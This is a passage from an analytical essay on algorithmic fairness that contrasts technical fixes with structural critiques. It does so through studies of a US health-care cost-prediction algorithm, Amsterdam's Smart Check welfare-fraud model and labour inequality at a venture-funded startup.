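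Tang and colleagues call it a paradox that the quota does this kind of harm more easily as the regions become more equal. But the paradox depends on the admissions procedure. Their proof assumes that the college admits the same share of each group from both regions, which requires a separate cutoff for each region. If the college used one cutoff per group, majority applicants from the poor region would face the higher cutoff no matter how unequal the regions were. The Supreme Court has prohibited racial quotas in college admissions since 1978, so the model is a warning about a type of remedy, not about current US practice.

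The second study uses 2023 census data from California. Among African American women, median income was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. Grouping people only by race and sex would hide these large differences. The areas did not necessarily cause them, because people with more money can choose where to live and the deprivation index itself measures socioeconomic disadvantage.

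Tang and colleagues also tested a technical fix on census data. They trained models to predict whether people had high incomes, then enforced statistical parity among African American, White and Asian people. In one common type of model, the largest gap between groups fell from 14 percentage points to 2.5, with almost no loss of accuracy. But an auditor who checked only this overall gap would have missed most of the disparity within areas, where the gap was 4.4 points in the least deprived, 8.9 in the middle and 9.8 in the most deprived.

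In the third study, Tang and colleagues analyzed about 54,000 breast-cancer screening records from some 45,000 patients of OSF HealthCare, a US hospital system. White women in poor areas had their first screening more than three years later, on average, than White women in rich areas, although the same guideline applied to both. In a simulation of 10,000 screenings in the poor area, adopting the rich area's screening ages raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461, or about 7%. Because of how the simulation defined early detection, earlier screening was very unlikely to lower the count, so the useful result is the size of the gain. Tang and colleagues make no claim about what causes the delay.

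### What still divides the two camps

Tang and colleagues are atypical of their field. In *Fairness Across Fields*, Valença and de Souza Santos (2026) compared 45 software-engineering articles on fairness with 25 from the human sciences. All 45 engineering articles defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how a system distributes its results, while the human-science articles emphasized history, structural inequality and power. The selection probably exaggerates the contrast, since one criterion for including human-science articles was criticism of engineers' approaches.

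Joyce and computer scientists can also mean different things by "structural." In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis in computer science, Ferrara (2026) objects to treating people as isolated data points, as Joyce might. But Ferrara uses "structural" for any setting in which relationships shape outcomes, such as a social network or a ranking, and many of the remedies are better algorithms. Joyce uses the word to call for changes to institutions rather than algorithms.

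Tang and colleagues are closer to Joyce, since they want research to identify conditions that policy could improve. They propose better data on places, fairness measures that compare areas as well as groups, and causal models that show where to intervene. With these tools, a college might find that school funding explains most of the racial gap in its admissions. But legislators and local voters set school budgets, and voters in the rich region may like the current arrangement. Better measurement could strengthen the poor region's case, but it wouldn't give the region more votes. An investigator using Kleinberg and colleagues' method would not blame the algorithm for a gap that comes from outside the decision process, and can end the inquiry into the algorithm there, which leaves open Joyce's questions about who pays, who decides and who benefits.

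## Three cases that test where the cause lies

Researchers can more easily find out who pays for a system, who decides what it does and who benefits when they can see both the system and the organization around it. Researchers and journalists have had this kind of access to a US health-care algorithm, a welfare model in Amsterdam and a startup in San Francisco.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

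US health systems run "care management" programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help choose patients. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these products at an academic hospital. They compared its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with the patients' insurance claims and medical records. The hospital automatically put forward patients with the top 3% of scores for its program and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile.

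The software did not use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict the cost of a patient's care the next year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference that an auditor who checked only costs would have missed.

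The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transportation, time off work and child care, and that discrimination and distrust also contribute. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

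To estimate how many Black patients the software had passed over, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models on the same data, changing only the target variable.

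| Target variable | Black share of the top 3% | Top 3%'s share of all costs | Top 3%'s share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, to 26.7%. The group chosen this way also accounted for less of the total spending, which matters to an organization trying to save money. The share is well below the simulated 46.5%, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance.

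The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. In a test on the company's data, a new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test did not change anyone's care, but the researchers and the company planned to include the improvement in a later version.

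The case is good evidence for technical fixes. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable" (the label is the variable the algorithm is trained to predict), and their fix needed neither a new statistical method nor data on race in the model. Human review had done much less to correct the bias. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

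Joyce's account better explains why the company chose the wrong target. The programs exist partly to save money, and predicting cost was standard across the industry. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost. Sensitivity training for the programmers would probably not have changed the choice of target. But nonprofit hospitals and government agencies built similar tools, so profit is not the whole explanation. Cost is also a convenient target because insurers record it precisely, while health has no single measure.

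The new target also leaves most of the unequal access in place. It directs extra care to some people who had received too little, but it does not add places to the program or help patients below the cutoff. It may still have some of the old problem, because an illness enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it. Black patients in the study were sicker than White patients but averaged fewer outpatient visits a year, 4.3 compared with 4.9.

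### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, in 2019. That year the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

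Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find a larger share of the applications with serious errors. Its investigators can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organizations, describes how carefully the city proceeded. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality, age or postal code. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project.

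In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, one of the three organizations, tested several versions of the model. The city had decided that the model should wrongly flag the same share of each group. The original version wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Among the applicants it flagged, however, it was wrong less often about non-Dutch applicants (33.3%) than about Dutch ones (39.6%). The same conflict between measures arose over COMPAS, also because the groups' underlying rates differed. In Amsterdam, the published rates imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones merited investigation.

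The city then gave more weight in the training data to Western applicants' applications that had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants' applications that had not. In tests, this nearly eliminated the gap by nationality, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and the pattern of errors reversed.

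| Who screened the applications | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model, in tests | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch applicants (by about 30%) and non-Western applicants (almost twice as often) |
| Reweighted model, in tests | Men and full-time parents, with almost no gap between Western and non-Western applicants |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Women (by 22%), Dutch nationals and applicants with children |

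The model also increased the number of investigations and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Accounts of the pilot differ on how closely the city could compare the model with caseworkers. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare their biases. According to the Pulitzer Center report, a human also reviewed each application. The city ended the pilot in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists it as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more effective than staff.

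A shift in the data explains part of the failure. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the model's threshold was too low and that raising it would easily have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would then mean wrongly flagging 98 women and 80 men, a difference that could plausibly be chance. If the error rates were higher, chance would be a less likely explanation. The city also admitted that deciding which applications merited investigation was partly subjective, so the measured errors depend on its staff's judgment.

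The correction adjusted for nationality in old cases, which did not guarantee that the model would treat parents, women or the next year's applicants fairly. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that the model could still discriminate against migrant women even if it treated migrants fairly on average. Joyce and colleagues call this problem intersectionality.

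De Zwart and many welfare recipients also thought the project had the wrong aim. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of recipients and advocates, first heard about Smart Check in the fall of 2021. It persuaded the city to drop age and other variables. In March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council's members were more concerned about the cost of living, constant paperwork and the city's distrust of them. De Zwart asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

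Benefit recipients elsewhere have similar doubts. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain, who chose between a slow decision by a person and a faster one by AI with more wrongful rejections. Recipients were more reluctant than non-recipients to accept AI, and non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it. Offering a right of appeal to a human administrator raised trust only slightly.

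The pilot does not settle whether the aim was wrong. A better-calibrated model might have found more errors with fewer investigations, and the council would still have objected. But the process does support one of Joyce's points about power. The people the model would be used to assess were consulted early and won real changes to the design, but they could not stop the project. Elected city council members learned of it only in the month the pilot was due to start. The city's own power was limited too. A spokesperson said that national law "obliges municipalities to punish".

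Supporters of the technical approach can point out that the project exposed bias among caseworkers, which the city had not tried to correct systematically. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months to refine the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping it meant going back to a process that was also biased. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the old process discriminated and said the council had always argued this. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

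### A startup and its investors

Benjamin Shestakofsky, one of Joyce's co-authors on the 2021 research agenda, studied inequality inside a technology startup he calls AllDone, whose website connected customers with plumbers, tutors and other local services. He worked there for 19 months in 2012 and 2013, starting as an unpaid intern and becoming director of customer support, as he recounts in his dissertation, *Working Algorithms* (Shestakofsky 2018).

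Venture capital funds paid for AllDone's growth. They buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell them later for much more. In *Q&A with Benjamin Shestakofsky, author of Behind the Startup* (Au, 2024), Shestakofsky says that these funds expect nine out of ten of their startups to fail. One success can make up for the losses. For example, the venture firm Sequoia's first $585,000 in Airbnb became more than $4 billion. Each startup therefore has to grow fast enough to look like it could be that success.

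*Structures of Capital and Sociotechnical Change* (Shestakofsky and Petre, 2024) describes how this affected daily decisions at AllDone. The product manager told the staff to consider what investors in the next funding round would want to see. When an engineer proposed giving sellers more control over their profiles, the director of engineering rejected the idea because the company was losing money and needed a "storyline" for investors. He also argued that new users came from search engines, not referrals. A company without venture capital might have rejected the idea for that reason too.

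The company divided its work among three sites.

| Site | Workforce | Main work | Pay and ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | About 20 employees, nearly all men | Designing and testing the product | Competitive salaries and stock options |
| Philippines | About 200 contractors, more than two-thirds of them women | Routine data work | An average of $2.50 an hour and almost no stock |
| Las Vegas area | 10 contractors, almost all women | Telephone support | Low wages and almost no stock |

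Workers in the Philippines made every match between customers and sellers by hand, though customers might have assumed that software did it. The engineers chose not to automate the task because they wanted to spend their time on growth. In the first half of 2012, the matching team grew from 30 to 68 people.

When AllDone changed its prices, its Las Vegas workers dealt with the consequences. To attract more funding, the company replaced a monthly fee with a charge for each customer contact, so some sellers might pay ten times as much. Ten support agents had to call the sellers and explain. According to Penn Today's *'Behind the Startup' looks at venture capital and inequality*, sellers insulted them for eight hours a day, and every agent cried at some point. Revenue rose, and AllDone soon raised more money. Investors eventually valued it at more than $3 billion.

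Remote contractors made up 92% of the workforce but received almost none of this wealth. One early employee in San Francisco acquired a 1% stake. At a valuation of $3 billion, 1% is worth $30 million, which would be about $143,000 each if divided among 210 contractors. Later funding rounds dilute early stakes, so that employee probably ended up with less.

The Filipino workers nevertheless valued their jobs. Shestakofsky told Au that the work was monotonous but not necessarily stressful compared with their other options, and that managers were too busy with growth to push such low-paid workers harder. He also acknowledges that, as a manager, he saw little of what workers said or did when managers were absent. They may have been more critical in private.

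A technical fairness fix would not have helped these workers. An auditor could have checked whether sellers of different races received equal numbers of customers, but ensuring that they did would not have raised wages in the Philippines. Automating the matching would have eliminated the workers' jobs. The founders and investors could have shared the stock more widely, as Joyce's emphasis on organizations would suggest.

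A computer scientist could fairly reply that AllDone's inequality is not algorithmic bias, because it was between groups of the company's own workers, while the health-care software and Smart Check ranked people who needed something from an institution. Companies without venture capital also hire cheaper labor abroad, and wages in the Philippines were low before AllDone arrived. Gender and race may have mattered as well. In UC Press' *Q&A with Benjamin Shestakofsky, author of Behind the Startup*, he says they were inseparable from managers' judgments of what work was worth. But job, location and gender overlapped so heavily at AllDone that it is hard to measure the effect of each.

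Shestakofsky proposes other forms of ownership in *Behind the Startup* (Shestakofsky 2024). One example is Up & Go, a worker-owned house-cleaning platform in New York. It pays its workers 95% of its revenue, and their wages average $22.25 an hour, about $5 above the local average. This shows that a platform can operate under worker ownership, but not that AllDone could have grown as fast that way. Shestakofsky notes that many cooperatives struggle to raise initial financing.

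### The missing comparisons

None of the three cases includes an experiment that changed an institution while holding the technology constant. Obermeyer and colleagues came closest to isolating a technical cause. They changed only the target variable and kept the same data and training method, so the target must account for the difference between their models. They did not test what would lead a hospital to choose a better target, or how much the bias would shrink if Black patients had equal access to care. The trial that assigned patients to Black or White doctors suggests that changes in the health system can matter, but it did not involve the software.

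In Amsterdam, the applicants, the period and the consequences of being flagged all changed between the tests and the pilot. To tell a faulty correction from a shift in the data, the city could have run both versions of the model and its caseworkers on the same new applications, without telling investigators which of the three had flagged each one. This comparison would still not have shown whether the city should be looking for fraud at all.

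Shestakofsky heard managers cite investors' wishes to explain their decisions. This is direct evidence of their reasons, but it does not show what the same managers would have done with other funding. Chartbeat, the company Petre studied, sold audience data to newsrooms. It does not provide that comparison because it also relied on venture capital. Some of its clients wanted advice on using the data, but an employee explained that consulting firms "don't raise venture capital". A similar company with different owners might have sold them that advice, or might have decided it was not worth the effort.
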